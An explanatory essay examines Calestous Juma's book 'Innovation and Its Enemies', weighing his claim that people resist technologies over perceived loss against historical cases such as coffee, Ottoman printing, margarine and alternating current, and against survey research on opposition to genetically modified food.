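# Calestous Juma's "Innovation and Its Enemies": why societies resist new technologies

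## What the book argues: people resist loss, not novelty

The Kenyan scholar Calestous Juma published *Innovation and Its Enemies: Why People Resist New Technologies* with Oxford University Press in 2016. Juma studied nearly 600 years of disputes over new technologies and concluded that people oppose a technology because they expect to lose income, identity, a worldview or power, and seldom just because it is new. Such an expectation, whether right or wrong, is a perceived loss. The Belfer Center, the Harvard research centre where Juma worked, lists eleven chapters on its page for the book. Nine of them each follow one technology: coffee, the printing of the Koran, margarine, farm machinery, electricity, mechanical refrigeration, recorded sound, transgenic crops (crops carrying a gene transferred from another organism) and a genetically engineered salmon.

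### Juma and his question

Juma grew up on the Kenyan shore of Lake Victoria, one of 14 children. He became the first science correspondent of Kenya's *Daily Nation*, took a doctorate at the University of Sussex, and in 1988 founded the African Centre for Technology Studies in Nairobi, which brought researchers and policymakers together. He then headed the secretariat of the United Nations Convention on Biological Diversity before becoming a professor at Harvard. He died on 15 December 2017, aged 64. "Seeds of Change", his obituary in *The Economist*, recounts how his father brought cassava cuttings to the village, and how the neighbours at first refused them because they thought the unknown tubers would breed demons. The cassava later gave the flood-prone area a steady supply of food. The story fits awkwardly with Juma's later thesis that people resist loss rather than novelty, since the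 neighbours seem to have feared the plant's strangeness more than any loss.

The book grew out of Juma's UN post, which led him to ask why people would fight a technology that served their own stated aim. In the late 1990s he oversaw international negotiations on the regulation of genetically modified crops. Supporters said the crops would let farmers use less pesticide, and the environmentalists who opposed the crops had attacked pesticides for years. Juma told the Washington Post's Steven Overly, in *Humans once opposed coffee and refrigeration* (2016), that the two camps seemed to share a goal. He spent 16 years on the study that followed, according to *Why important innovations stall* (2016), the Belfer Center's press release for the book.

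Juma wanted African farmers to have modified seeds, and The Economist reports that he left the UN in protest at the restrictions in the Cartagena protocol, an agreement on modified organisms signed in 2000. His lack of neutrality matters to his argument that people's stated objections to a technology are often not their only reasons for opposing it.

### Creative destruction

Juma took his starting point from the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter (1883–1950). In the chapter on *Creative Destruction* in *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy* (third edition, 1950), Schumpeter described how new goods, production methods, markets and forms of organisation constantly remake a capitalist economy from within, each time destroying part of what existed before. His examples included the progression from the mail-coach to the airplane and from the water wheel to the modern power plant. He thought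 price competition, which economists had concentrated on, was almost trivial beside competition from a new commodity or technology, which strikes existing firms at "their foundations and their very lives". In retail, for example, department stores and mail-order houses threaten a small shopkeeper more than another small shop does.

He added that this competition has an effect even when it is only a threat: "It disciplines before it attacks." This may be the most useful remark in the chapter for Juma's purposes, because if firms and workers respond to a rival that has not yet arrived, opposition can begin while a technology is still expensive, clumsy and rare. Juma says that many technologies start out that way. Mukherjee Das (2016), reviewing *Innovation and Its Enemies*, quotes a passage (p. 18) in which Juma describes disruptive technologies as often worse than the established ones at first,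 and dominant only after improvement and marketing.

Economists have since modeled the idea mathematically. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) gave half of that year's economics prize to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, in whose 1992 model growth comes from better products that push out the firms selling older ones. Some of the losses Juma writes about therefore come from the same process that produces growth, not from accident or poor planning. The Academy warned that established companies and interest groups will block innovation unless societies manage the resulting conflicts.

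The other half of that prize went to Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University. Long before Juma's book appeared, Mokyr (1996) argued in a paper also called *Innovation and Its Enemies* that people who resist innovation are usually acting rationally to protect their interests, and that some resistance may even benefit society by providing stability. Juma cites Mokyr and also explains resistance by people's interests, but he adds a good deal of psychology.

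### From a threat to an objection

Juma argues that when a new technology threatens an existing arrangement, some people expect to lose from the change, and they present their opposition to it as a concern about morals, health or the environment.

Juma calls the threatened arrangement the incumbent, meaning a person, firm, institution or practice whose position rests on the existing technology. He traces technological controversies to "tensions between the need to innovate and the pressure to maintain continuity" (p. 5, quoted in Logan Cochrane's *Enemies of Innovation*). If he is right, a technology that threatens no incumbent should spread with little trouble. Juma thought the mobile phone confirmed this. Cochrane reports him as noting that phones and transgenic crops both carried possible health risks, yet people everywhere took up phones while governments negotiated treaties about the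 crops. In the Thought Economics interview *Why We Embrace and Resist Innovation*, he explained that phones had not competed with incumbent practices, whereas improved farming methods may threaten to replace labour. The comparison is suggestive but is weak evidence on its own, because a phone also gives its owner an immediate and visible benefit, while a pest-resistant crop gives no such benefit to the person who eats it.

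In Samantha Spooner's interview with him for *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, Juma named four things people expect to lose: income, identity, worldview and power. Income, the most obvious, includes wages, profits and jobs. Identity is people's sense of who they are, to the extent that a product or way of life supports it. For example, Britons who drank their tea at home had little wish to become people who sat in coffee shops. A worldview is a set of beliefs about how things are and ought to be. Power is the authority or influence someone has under the old arrangement, such as that of Ottoman religious leaders when scribes copied the Koran by hand.

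Juma gives a slightly different list in his article *Innovation and Its Discontents*, reprinted in The New Dawn, where he names employment, income, power and identity but not worldview. Worldview is also the hardest item to describe as a loss. A dairy farmer can put a figure on lost customers, but someone who thinks it wrong to move genes between species has no such figure. If that objection also counts as a loss, the thesis comes close to being true by definition.

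In *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, Mokyr (1997) is more exact than Juma about income. He asks whether the person under threat can switch to the new technology. Owners of machinery usually can. When steam undercut water power in Lancashire, mill owners lost on their old sites but could buy steam engines, and they put up rather little resistance. A craftsman cannot sell one skill and buy another, and learning gets harder with age, so skilled workers past their apprenticeship have the most reason to fight, even if their children may adapt easily. Workers may also lose things that wages don't measure, such as control over their hours or a community that breaks up when production moves.

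Juma told Overly that resistance comes from people with commercial interests in existing products, people who identify with those products, and people who might lose power through the change. These three groups roughly match the kinds of loss. They also include more people than the word "enemies" suggests, since consumers who simply like things as they are belong to them.

How these people respond is a separate matter from who they are, and the Belfer Center's release sorts the responses into four kinds:

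- Intuition covers quick reactions, often of disgust, with roots in evolved fears. New foods provoke it easily. Juma told students at Bentley University, as Joanna Howarth reports in *Here's Why People Resist New Technologies*, that humans instinctively react to novel things in a self-protective way.
- Vested interests are stakes in the existing order. The example is the Luddites, the British textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century.
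- Intellectual arguments include philosophical objections to manipulating nature, and the complaint that robots in factories are dehumanising.
- Psychological factors get the thinnest treatment in the release, which mentions only opposition to businesses that try to change how people choose food and health products. Adam Thierer, in the Technology Liberation Front's *Book Review* (2016), fills the gap from the book itself: Juma draws on status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever is already in place, and on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size.

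These categories overlap. *Why important innovations stall* uses the Luddites as an example of vested interests, but also calls their revolt a clash of economic worldviews and moral values. The remark about instinct is also in tension with the claim that people do not fear newness. Juma's answer, so far as he has one, is that new things alarm us because we might lose something by them.

Juma writes that many debates over new technologies are about risks to morals, health and the environment, but that "behind these genuine concerns often lie deeper, but unacknowledged, socioeconomic considerations" (p. 6, as Cochrane quotes it). He calls the concerns "genuine" and says "often", so he is not claiming that people who raise health concerns are lying, or that every such concern hides an interest. In the Thought Economics interview, he points out that opponents often shift their arguments with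 the nature and context of the debate. This could be because the stated reason is a cover, or because they have several reasons and lead with whichever one their audience will listen to.

### Perception and evidence

Juma writes that much of the concern about new technologies comes from a "perception of loss" and need not rest on firm evidence that anyone has lost anything (p. 11, quoted in Thierer's review). He made a stronger claim to Spooner, saying that perceptions, not actual evidence, drive resistance. On his account, people react emotionally to a product that challenges their outlook, then collect evidence to support what they already feel. He concluded that scientific evidence of safety may harden their opposition if it doesn't address the loss they expect.

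The perception of loss can still be accurate. People who bred horses for farm work thought tractors would displace their animals, and they were right. The Luddites are a more mixed case. As Mokyr's 1997 paper recounts, nineteenth-century Britain did not suffer the lasting rise in unemployment they feared. But the factories preferred women and children, and older artisans by and large did not go to work in them, so a man of fifty who expected the machines to ruin him could have been correct about his own prospects. Juma uses "perception" for both accurate and mistaken fears. His evidence does not show that resisters are generally mistaken, though the word makes that easy to assume.

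### Technologies that substitute and technologies that augment

Juma also argued, in a World Economic Forum article titled *Why do people resist new technologies?*, that society tends to reject technologies that substitute for our humanity and embrace those that augment it. By augmenting he meant serving our desires for inclusion, purpose, challenge, meaning and closeness to nature. He thought people would put up with even high cost and constant breakdowns from a technology that does this.

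The idea has some merit. A machine that takes over someone's work may take away their sense of purpose as well as their pay, which would help explain why offering money does not always end resistance. But the idea is a weak basis for prediction, as Juma's main example shows. Motorola's first mobile phone, in 1983, cost $4,000, weighed two pounds and took ten hours to charge for half an hour of talk. Americans were slow to adopt it, and he says that the early models did little to augment our humanity. Later, Kenyan entrepreneurs built money transfer on the phone, Africans adopted it in great numbers, and he says that it augmented our humanity in ways nobody had foreseen. In both cases he seems to judge the phone by its sales. A useful prediction would have to say whether a product will augment our humanity before it reaches the market, and the article gives no way to do that.

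### Few gainers or few losers

Expected losses fall unevenly, and readers can easily misunderstand Juma on this point because his work and the discussion of it contain two different patterns.

Juma wrote for the World Economic Forum that public resistance to a technology grows when people believe its benefits will go to a few while its risks fall on many. He used this to explain why the public so often opposes technologies that large corporations promote. Someone who expects no share of the benefit has no reason to accept the risk, so even a small one seems unfair and not worth taking. According to the Belfer Center, one of the book's conclusions is that societies with great economic and political inequities are likely to have fiercer controversies over technology, presumably because people who have watched earlier gains go to the top expect the same of the next ones. Resistance also grows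 when the risks come now and the benefits come later, because those who carry the risks may never see the benefits. Juma remarked that telling them future generations will be better off "does not protect us from the wrath of current ones".

Summaries of the book sometimes reverse this. *Innovation and Its Enemies*, an article from The World Academy of Sciences (TWAS) based on an interview with Juma, says that resistance typically comes from established industries and social orders that fear displacement. In this account, the losses are concentrated among a few people, while many others gain. Several of Juma's own cases look like this. Margarine, for example, offered every household a cheaper spread, while the dairy industry had the most to lose.

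A small group of people who stand to lose from an innovation can hold it up, even when it benefits nearly everyone, because each of them has more at stake. Take a hypothetical product that saves each of a million buyers $5 and costs each of a thousand established producers $3,000. The buyers gain $5 million and the producers lose $3 million, so society is $2 million better off. But each producer has 600 times as much at stake as each buyer. A producer will travel to the capital, pay a lobbyist and remember at the next election how the local member voted, but no sensible buyer will do any of that for $5.

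The buyers have more money at stake in total, but that doesn't help them much. Suppose each producer puts $300 into a campaign to ban the product, raising $300,000 in all. The buyers could match that with 30 cents each. But if the campaign fails, each buyer gets the $5 whether or not they contributed, so most will leave it to the others. In *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, Mokyr (1992) uses this free-rider problem to explain why the conservative side seems to have had the advantage: the final beneficiaries of technical change are almost always consumers, who are scattered.

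In principle, the buyers could compensate the producers. If each buyer handed over $3 of the $5, the producers would lose nothing and every buyer would still be $2 ahead. Mokyr's 1997 paper explains why this rarely happens directly. Somebody has to identify the losers and measure their losses, expecting compensation may change how people behave, and the gainers would have to organise, which they are bad at.

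But people with a lot to lose do not always manage to stop a new technology. Britain's handloom weavers faced ruin from the power loom and rioted in the 1820s without slowing its spread. In a 1992 article, Mokyr counts them among the cases in which the losers were more scattered than the gainers. Groups resisted more successfully when they lived close together, worked in old trades with their own institutions, and had already organised for other reasons. Much also depended on whether the government took their side.

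The two patterns therefore produce different opponents. Concentrated losses produce a lobby that goes to legislators and regulators, while the perception that only a few will gain produces a distrustful public that can refuse to buy and can vote. Both may well appear in the same dispute. According to TWAS, resistance to pest-resistant crops came both from a farm sector with deep ties to the pesticide industry and from activists who warned of dangers to health and the environment. An incumbent with a great deal to lose also has reason to encourage the public's fear, because legislators will listen to a worried public more readily than to a worried industry. The American dairy industry evidently used this tactic when it told people that margarine caused sterility and baldness.

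## How incumbents resist: coffee, printing, margarine and electricity

Juma's book covers nine technologies, and the histories of coffee, printing, margarine and electricity include most of the methods incumbents use to defend themselves. The other five technologies are farm machinery, mechanical refrigeration, recorded sound, transgenic crops and a genetically engineered salmon.

### Coffee

Coffee is native to Ethiopia, and growers in what is now Yemen domesticated it in the fifteenth century. Imams drank it to stay awake for the call to prayer. Opposition began when ordinary people took it up and coffee houses opened. According to The World Academy of Sciences' article *Innovation and Its Enemies*, coffee houses overtook mosques as the main places where people met and exchanged ideas. Alex Trembath's review, *Change's Challengers* (2017), in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes Juma's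 description of them as a "secular forum for conversation" that drew people of every rank. Religious leaders and rulers stood to lose control over where people gathered and what they talked about. In public, though, the religious leaders argued against coffee by extending the idea of intoxication to cover it, since Islam forbids wine.

In Europe the incumbents were other drinks, chiefly beer in Germany and wine in France. A 1674 petition by English women claimed that coffee caused sterility and said that only people over 60 should drink it. The next year Charles II ordered the suppression of coffee houses. Juma suggests in his article *Innovation and Its Discontents* that the king probably cared less about the sterility rumour than about protecting the sellers of alcoholic drinks and tea. This is a guess, and Juma's account of the Middle East suggests that the king might also have disliked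 places where people of every rank talked freely. It is also doubtful that tea was an incumbent. Overly says the English were already hooked on it, but Juma describes it as newly introduced in 1675.

Coffee won in the end, and Juma told Overly the lesson was that a product overwhelmingly superior to its predecessors will probably succeed "no matter what". That fits Yemen, where coffee kept people awake better than khat, a leaf chewed as a stimulant, but it fits Germany less well, because beer and coffee do different things. By Juma's count, the debates over coffee lasted nearly three hundred years, so the rule is of little use to an innovator. The rule also can never be wrong if eventual success is the only test of superiority.

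### Printing the Koran

The main incumbents in the printing case were rulers and religious leaders. Juma writes in *Innovation and Its Discontents* that the Ottoman Empire forbade the printing of the Koran for nearly 400 years, and that Sultan Selim I "is said to have" made printing punishable by death in 1515. Scribes and calligraphers, many of them women, stood to lose their work, and religious leaders their authority.

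Juma thinks authority mattered more than jobs in the Ottoman resistance to printing. In 1727 the sultan allowed the printing of non-religious books, even though calligraphers protested by putting their inkstands and pencils in coffins and marching through Istanbul. The sultan's permission excluded religious books because the sultans' power rested on religious knowledge, and they had seen the press weaken the pope's authority during the Reformation. In his World Economic Forum article, Juma says the resistance faded once print seemed to reinforce the rulers' power. The rulers then gradually went against the earlier fatwas (religious rulings) that banned printing the Koran.

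There is no good evidence for the decree of 1515. The historian Kathryn Schwartz investigated its origin in her 2017 article *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* She concludes in the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print*, that the surviving sources do not support the idea of a ban. She argues that the story grew out of European scholars' attempts to explain why the Ottomans seemed inferior. Blair and Zeghal (2025), in *Kathryn Schwartz, Book Historian of the Modern Middle East*, add that she found only one European traveller who had reported the ban.

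That traveller was André Thevet, a French Franciscan. Pearse (2009) gives the passage in a blog post, *Printing banned by Islam*. Thevet wrote in 1584 that Bayezid II had forbidden the Turks in 1483 to use printed books, on pain of death, and that his son Selim had confirmed the order in 1515. The version Juma quotes forbids practising "the science of printing" instead. By contrast, the earliest surviving Ottoman edict on print, from 1588, protects two European merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, and orders officials to stop people seizing their goods.

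Ayalon reports in *The Arabic Print Revolution* that no one has found either decree in the archives, and that historians doubt such an order could have stayed in force for two centuries across so large an empire. Jewish printers worked in Istanbul from the mid-1490s and Armenian printers from 1567, in their own scripts. Any restriction must therefore have applied to books in Arabic script, not to printing as such.

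Pearse still argues that, whatever the legal position, there was "plainly a ban in practical effect" before 1727. He has some evidence, since another French traveller, Nicolas de Nicolay, reported that Jewish printers had no permission to print in Turkish or Arabic. But that rule may have applied only to non-Muslims, and the absence of printing does not by itself show that anyone prohibited it. There was also a little printing in Arabic script before 1727. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century* (2025) describes block-printed tax receipts from the 1690s, which may have been the work of the government or of forgers.

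Printing grew slowly after the sultan permitted it in 1727, which is even harder to reconcile with the idea that a ban had been holding back a public eager for books. Ibrahim Müteferrika, the printer who received the permit, produced sixteen titles before his death in 1746, and Istanbul's presses had added only eight more by 1800. Europe's printers had issued some 30,000 titles in their first fifty years. Ayalon argues that printing was largely redundant in a society that valued reading aloud and recitation above silent reading.

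Schwartz's finding removes the main evidence for a general ban, the decree of 1515, and leaves Juma's figure of nearly 400 years without a documented starting point. But part of his case still holds for the late printing of the Koran. The 1727 edict allowed dictionaries and works on history, medicine and astronomy, but left out religious law, commentary on the Koran, the traditions of the Prophet and theology. *Early Muslim Printing*, a thesis that is otherwise critical of the idea that Islam was a barrier to the press, says that Ottoman Muslims could not print religious texts in Arabic script until after 1800. Religious books did get special treatment, as Juma says, but the documents showing this begin two centuries after the 1515 decree.

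It is less certain whether the motive was power. The edict records that Müteferrika had asked to print only non-religious works, perhaps because he expected to be refused permission for religious ones. It also strongly emphasizes avoiding mistakes and appoints religious scholars to oversee the proofreading. Concern about mistakes was reasonable. Pearse cites the historian Karpat, who remarked that once printing of the Koran began, entrepreneurs rushed out defective copies for profit.

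Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who knew Ottoman Turkish and ran his own press, denied that printing was illegal, but his account still supports Juma's argument. He said the Turks had told Christians and Jews who wanted to introduce printing that they did not wish to deprive the copyists of a living. This is a clear case of perceived loss, though of income, the motive Juma ranks second. The account is doubtful, however, because Marsigli put the number of copyists in Istanbul at 80,000 or more. Ayalon calculates that for that to be true, about one breadwinner in three would have had to make books.

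Schwartz makes the more basic objection that asking why the Ottomans did not print is ahistorical, because the question treats Europe's experience as the normal one. Ayalon replies that historians can compare civilisations if they watch for their own biases. Schwartz's objection still matters for Juma, because people who do without a technology may not want it. To call that resistance, a historian has to find somebody who wanted to print and somebody who stopped them, and there is little evidence of either before 1727 beyond Marsigli and Nicolay.

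### Margarine

The evidence for the margarine case is far better, partly because the incumbents said openly what they wanted. The French chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès invented margarine in 1869. In the United States, Chicago meatpackers promoted it because it used up fat that had been going to waste, according to Encyclopedia Dubuque's *Oleomargarine*. Inverse's *America's Forgotten War on Margarine* reports that it cost about half as much as butter before taxes. Dairy farmers and creameries stood to lose income.

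Trembath notes that the dairy lobby was fractured and unorganised until it had margarine to fight. Its publicity claimed that margarine caused sterility and baldness, and that this "bull butter" contained dead horses and mad dogs. The federal government responded by taxing margarine and regulating its labelling, colouring and movement between states. In 1886 a Wisconsin congressman said he meant to destroy the product "by taxing it out of existence".

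The states went further. Thierer's review for the Technology Liberation Front reports that the dairy industry got five of them to require pink dye in imitation butter, and that others demanded black packaging. Seim (2008), in *The Butter-Margarine Controversy and “Two Cultures” at Iowa State College*, records that some banned the sale of margarine altogether. Iowa prohibited yellow margarine, though buyers could sometimes get a capsule of dye and colour it at home. Colour rules are useful to incumbents because an unappetising colour deters most buyers, and a legislature can require it without showing that the product is harmful.

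The dairy industry also put pressure on research. In April 1943 Iowa State College published *Putting Dairying on a War Footing*, a pamphlet that recommended margarine. A Cato Institute review of Juma's book credits the future Nobel laureate Theodore Schultz and colleagues, but the pamphlet's title page names only O. H. Brownlee, a doctoral student. Schultz headed the department and led the series in which the pamphlet appeared.

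Brownlee expected demand for milk in 1943 to reach about 140 billion pounds and production to fall about 20 billion pounds short. He argued that butter was a poor use of scarce milk because it used only the fat, and most of the leftover skim milk did not reach people as food. He also argued that margarine was a close nutritional substitute and cost less to make. He therefore proposed diverting milk from butter production and ending the taxes and licence fees on margarine.

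Dairy groups demanded that the college recall the pamphlet and dismiss those responsible. In Seim's account, they changed their argument to suit the audience. They complained to the college as taxpayers betrayed by their own institution. In a full-page newspaper advertisement, the American Dairy Association accused the economists of opposing the government's wartime food programme and of challenging "the dairy farmer's way of life". The college's president, Charles Friley, first told some 125 dairy representatives that the right to publish facts was not open to debate, but he later gave in and retracted the pamphlet. Criticism of the pamphlet's quality had some merit, since Schultz conceded that it needed much fuller documentation, though he insisted that its conclusions would stand.

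Schultz resigned that September and went to the University of Chicago. By 1945, sixteen of the department's 26 faculty members had left, according to ProMarket. Time reported that some had found better jobs, while others were tired of the college's deference to the Farm Bureau. In May 1944 the college issued a revised pamphlet, which Iowa State University's archive describes as more to the dairy industry's liking. But it also drew up a policy that would let social scientists publish without a committee's approval.

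Margarine eventually succeeded, partly because it was cheaper than butter. According to Inverse, rising butter prices and the Depression left many families with no other affordable spread, and manufacturers got parts of the colour laws struck down in the late 1940s. By then the dairy lobby had hampered margarine for some sixty years.

### Electricity

Thomas Edison had built his electrical business on direct current, which flows in one direction. His rival George Westinghouse promoted alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second and is easier to send over long distances. If customers switched, Edison would lose much of what he had invested.

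Edison and his supporters attacked alternating current as cruel and unsafe. *Of old habits and new ideas*, Popoola's (2017) review of Juma's book, describes how they electrocuted animals with 300 volts to prove this, which helped lead to the electric chair. Popoola reports the view that Edison knew the rival system was better and did not expect to stop it, but wanted to delay its adoption until he could recover his investment or move it elsewhere.

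This would explain why a capable businessman might run a campaign he expected to lose. Each year of public doubt brought another year's income from equipment he had already paid for. It also means that an incumbent can get what it wants from a fight even if the new technology wins. However, this reading depends on what Edison privately believed, and people with money in a system often persuade themselves that it is the better one. The danger was also real, since alternating current did kill the animals.

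The case is still one of Juma's best examples of people resisting a technology because of what they might lose rather than because it is new, since it is hard to believe that Edison was afraid of new inventions. Juma told Thought Economics that there are no entrepreneurs, only people who perform entrepreneurial functions at different times. Edison did so, then became a "fierce opponent of innovation" when it threatened his business. Successful innovators soon have a lot to protect, and so become incumbents.

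### What the cases can prove

Popoola complains that Juma never explains why he chose these nine technologies. He is surprised that the book has no chapter on the birth-control pill, which has been controversial for decades. The pill would have been a harder test of Juma's argument about incumbents, because many of its opponents have no competing product to defend. Popoola also objects that, apart from coffee and printing, the cases concentrate on the United States, which could distort the picture of incumbents' tactics. The margarine fight, for instance, was strongly shaped by a political system that let each state set its own rules about colour.

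A more serious problem is that most of the nine technologies later succeeded. Readers already know that coffee, print and alternating current turned out well, so the people who fought them look foolish or selfish. Juma acknowledged to The World Academy of Sciences that some innovations, such as asbestos and cigarettes, ended tragically, and complained that people now judge every new technology by such disasters. But he gave neither product a chapter. A book about asbestos, cigarettes and seven similar products could make the resisters look wise, and its choice of cases would be no more one-sided than his.

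The cases can show how incumbents fight, but not how often resistance is mistaken, because that would require a fair sample that included harmful technologies and technologies that nobody opposed. Juma writes that "the topics may have changed, but the tactics have not" (p. 143, quoted in Thierer's review). He may well be right, but people use exaggeration and scare stories against dangerous products as well as safe ones, so recognizing a familiar tactic is little help in judging whether the complaint is justified.

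The investor Marc Andreessen has likened resistance to artificial intelligence to Britain's red flag laws, which required a man with a flag to walk ahead of a motor vehicle. In his blog post *The red flag (not that one)* (2026), the economist John Quiggin points out that Parliament passed those laws because of steam traction engines, which might frighten horses. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878, before Karl Benz had built his first petrol car. It repealed the rest in 1896 under pressure from a small, wealthy motoring lobby, when England had at most a few dozen cars.

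Speed limits of 14 and then 20 miles per hour followed. Drivers largely ignored them, and Parliament abolished them in 1931. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people. About 70 per cent of the dead were pedestrians and cyclists, though barely one household in ten owned a car. Juma says the public turns against a technology when, as here, a few people benefit and many bear the risk. The Pedestrians' Association, founded in 1929, campaigned for controls. In 1935 the government set a limit of 30 miles per hour in built-up areas and enforced it with unmarked police cars and more than 75,000 fines in the first full calendar year. Road deaths fell by over 10 per cent in the first year.

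A single year's fall can have several causes, and Quiggin attributes the much larger improvement since then to many measures, including roundabouts, safer cars and better driver training. Still, the campaigners made the car less deadly without stopping its spread, an outcome that Juma's selection of cases tends to hide. If Parliament had dismissed them as enemies of innovation, more people would probably have died.

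Juma could have accepted this. In an interview with Thought Economics, he rejected the assumption that societies should always embrace innovation, and said that people may support one change and oppose another. He added that people question the uses of new technologies and do not really oppose the technologies themselves. That is true of Britain's pedestrians in the 1930s, who wanted slower cars, but the American dairy lobby opposed margarine itself, and in 1941 was still calling for the "complete extermination of oleomargarine".

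## Loss, ignorance or moral conviction: what drives opposition

Lost income explains why dairy farmers fought margarine, but most people who object to a new technology do not sell the product it would replace. The Cato Institute's reviewer asks why so many people who gain from innovations also oppose them. Juma would answer that these people expect to lose something too, perhaps their identity or their power. According to the knowledge-deficit view, they do not understand the technology, so education would win them over. Some may instead hold a moral conviction that no benefit or compensation would change.

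Each explanation calls for a different response. If Juma is right that people oppose technologies because they fear loss, developers should offer opponents a share of the gains and a say in the decisions. If ignorance is the cause, scientists should teach the public about the technology. If people think a technology is wrong in itself, neither response is likely to work, and society will have to settle the matter by moral argument and votes.

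Each of the three explanations has something in its favour. Juma's can explain why the same public welcomed mobile phones and distrusted transgenic crops. The gap between scientists and the public supports the knowledge-deficit view. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) cites a survey in which 88 per cent of members of a large American scientific association thought genetically modified (GM) food safe to eat, against 37 per cent of the public. In another survey, 54 per cent of Americans said they knew very little or nothing about biotechnology.

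Scott and colleagues illustrate the moral explanation with trade in human organs, which many people think is wrong even if it would make people better off on average. Psychologists call this kind of belief a protected value. People who hold one see no need to justify it further and refuse to trade it off against other goods, especially money. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?*, a study of American and Canadian views on gene editing in farming, adds that people may refuse to choose at all when they find the question itself repugnant. Such people may well see an offer of compensation as a bribe.

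### Transgenic crops and salmon

Transgenic food is a good test because its opponents include both people with money at stake and shoppers with none.

Juma told Spooner that much of the African opposition to transgenic crops comes from "a deep feeling of being excluded from the technology", which leads people to reject products developed without local input. He also mentioned perceived risks to existing farming systems. Those risks are clearly perceived losses, but exclusion is harder to describe as a loss, because people can't lose a technology they never had. Juma could reply that a country that depends on foreign seed loses some power over its own farming, which is plausible, though he offered no figures to support it.

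Scott and colleagues note that opponents have strongly resisted programmes to give golden rice to subsistence farmers in Africa and Asia. The rice contains a nutrient that the body turns into vitamin A. Because a nonprofit develops it for the poor, people who mainly resent corporate profits should object to it less than to a company's crop. Scott and colleagues conclude that hostility to corporations cannot fully explain the opposition. This evidence is less of a problem for Juma's point about exclusion, because a nonprofit can leave out local scientists as easily as a company can.

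Genetic Literacy Project's *Remembering Calestous Juma, defender of agricultural innovation and GMOs* recounts that activists vilified Juma for defending genetically modified crops. Yet his 1989 book *The Gene Hunters* had warned that biotechnology could harm Africa as well as help it. He also thought the crops would work only as part of a wider improvement in farming: "There is no use replacing your computer's processor if you don't have electricity." By that reasoning, some farmers may turn down the seed because it would do them little good, rather than out of fear of loss or ignorance.

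The last case in Juma's book is the AquAdvantage salmon, which its developers engineered to grow faster. Don Young, a congressman from Alaska, where wild salmon is a major industry, said, "If I can keep this up long enough, I can break that company," a remark the Cato Institute's review quotes from the book. Fishing interests do not explain why shoppers elsewhere might also recoil from the fish. When Scott and colleagues asked Americans to imagine someone eating GM tuna, tomatoes, apples or milk, opponents of genetic engineering reported a good deal of disgust. Squeamish shoppers had no financial reason to stop the salmon, but they were allies for Young's constituents, who did.

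### What opponents know

Juma rejected the knowledge-deficit view that people oppose new technologies out of ignorance. According to *Why important innovations stall*, he thought concerns commonly come from well-informed people, and that education programmes which assume ignorance alienate the public. He told Thought Economics that education may even have sharpened society's ability "to detect points of loss". For instance, a farmer who learns to read a seed contract may notice more terms to object to.

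Surveys give him little support on the science. Earlier research had found that strong opponents of GM food tend to think they understand it well but do badly when tested on genetics. Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023) extended this work in *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, which surveyed just over 2,000 British adults. They asked whether people trusted those in charge of genetic science and whether its benefits were exaggerated, then gave them 12 true-or-false science questions. People with strong views in either direction were more confident of their understanding than people in the middle, but only the strongest supporters also scored higher on the test. The most hostile groups were small, with 47 people on one of the attitude questions and 29 on the other, but the pattern held when the researchers drew samples of equal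 size from every group.

People who are confident in their knowledge are not always more hostile to GM food. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* reports that people who thought they knew more were more likely to accept that GM food is safe. In both studies, however, people who actually knew more were more favourable.

These tests mostly measure textbook science. A smallholder could wrongly believe that ordinary tomatoes have no genes and still know what seed costs and who would lose work if weeding became unnecessary. Juma may be right that critics are well informed about what they stand to lose, even if he is wrong about how well they understand biology.

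The best evidence for the knowledge-deficit view comes from an experiment. For *Modifying attitudes about modified foods* (2019), McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues recruited 231 American undergraduates for a five-week study. In the middle three weeks, one group took short online lessons on genes, DNA and how scientists modify them, while a control group learned about nutrition. The genetics lessons contained no claims about whether GM food was safe and encouraged students to make up their own minds.

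Students who learned about genetics came to see GM food as less risky and more attractive. Their average attitude score rose from 4.60 to 5.06, while the control group's barely changed. By the end, 68 per cent of them would definitely eat GM food, compared with 48 per cent of the control group, according to the University of Rochester's summary. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on students' initial attitudes or how much they liked natural food.

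This contradicts Juma's claim that education does not reduce resistance. But McPhetres and colleagues also report that earlier campaigns stressing the low risks and the benefits had left opinion more polarised, which partly supports his warning that evidence of safety can harden opposition. They think their own lessons worked because the lessons explained the science without pushing a conclusion.

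The students probably had little to lose from GM food, so the result doesn't show whether lessons would win over someone with more to lose, such as a pesticide dealer. In a separate survey of 677 Americans, McPhetres and colleagues found that a preference for natural food predicted attitudes to GM food more than twice as strongly as knowledge of GM technology did, so ignorance was not the main influence.

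### Opposition that benefits do not change

Scott and colleagues wanted to know how many opponents would hold their position whatever the consequences. In the summer of 2013 they surveyed Americans recruited by a polling firm to match the population in age, sex and income. They asked whether people opposed the genetic engineering of plants and animals, and whether governments should prohibit it however great the benefits and however small the risks. Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 64 per cent opposed it. Among these opponents, 71 per cent wanted it prohibited regardless, a group the researchers classed as absolutists.

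On a nine-point scale, absolutists' disgust at the idea of eating GM food averaged 5.5, compared with 4.4 for other opponents and 2.6 for supporters. People who felt more disgust also supported legal restrictions more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for how risky each person thought the food was. Trust in institutions such as agricultural companies made no significant difference in that analysis. This fits poorly with Juma's account, which linked public opposition to the belief that only a few would gain. However, the survey measured how much benefit people saw in GM food, not who they thought would receive it.

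Arguments for GM food had little effect in a pilot study of 355 people. Some participants rated ten such arguments, including its potential to prevent blindness and hunger among the poor, before they answered the questions about prohibition. Of these, 29 per cent were absolutists, compared with 35 per cent of those who answered the questions first. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real effect of that size.

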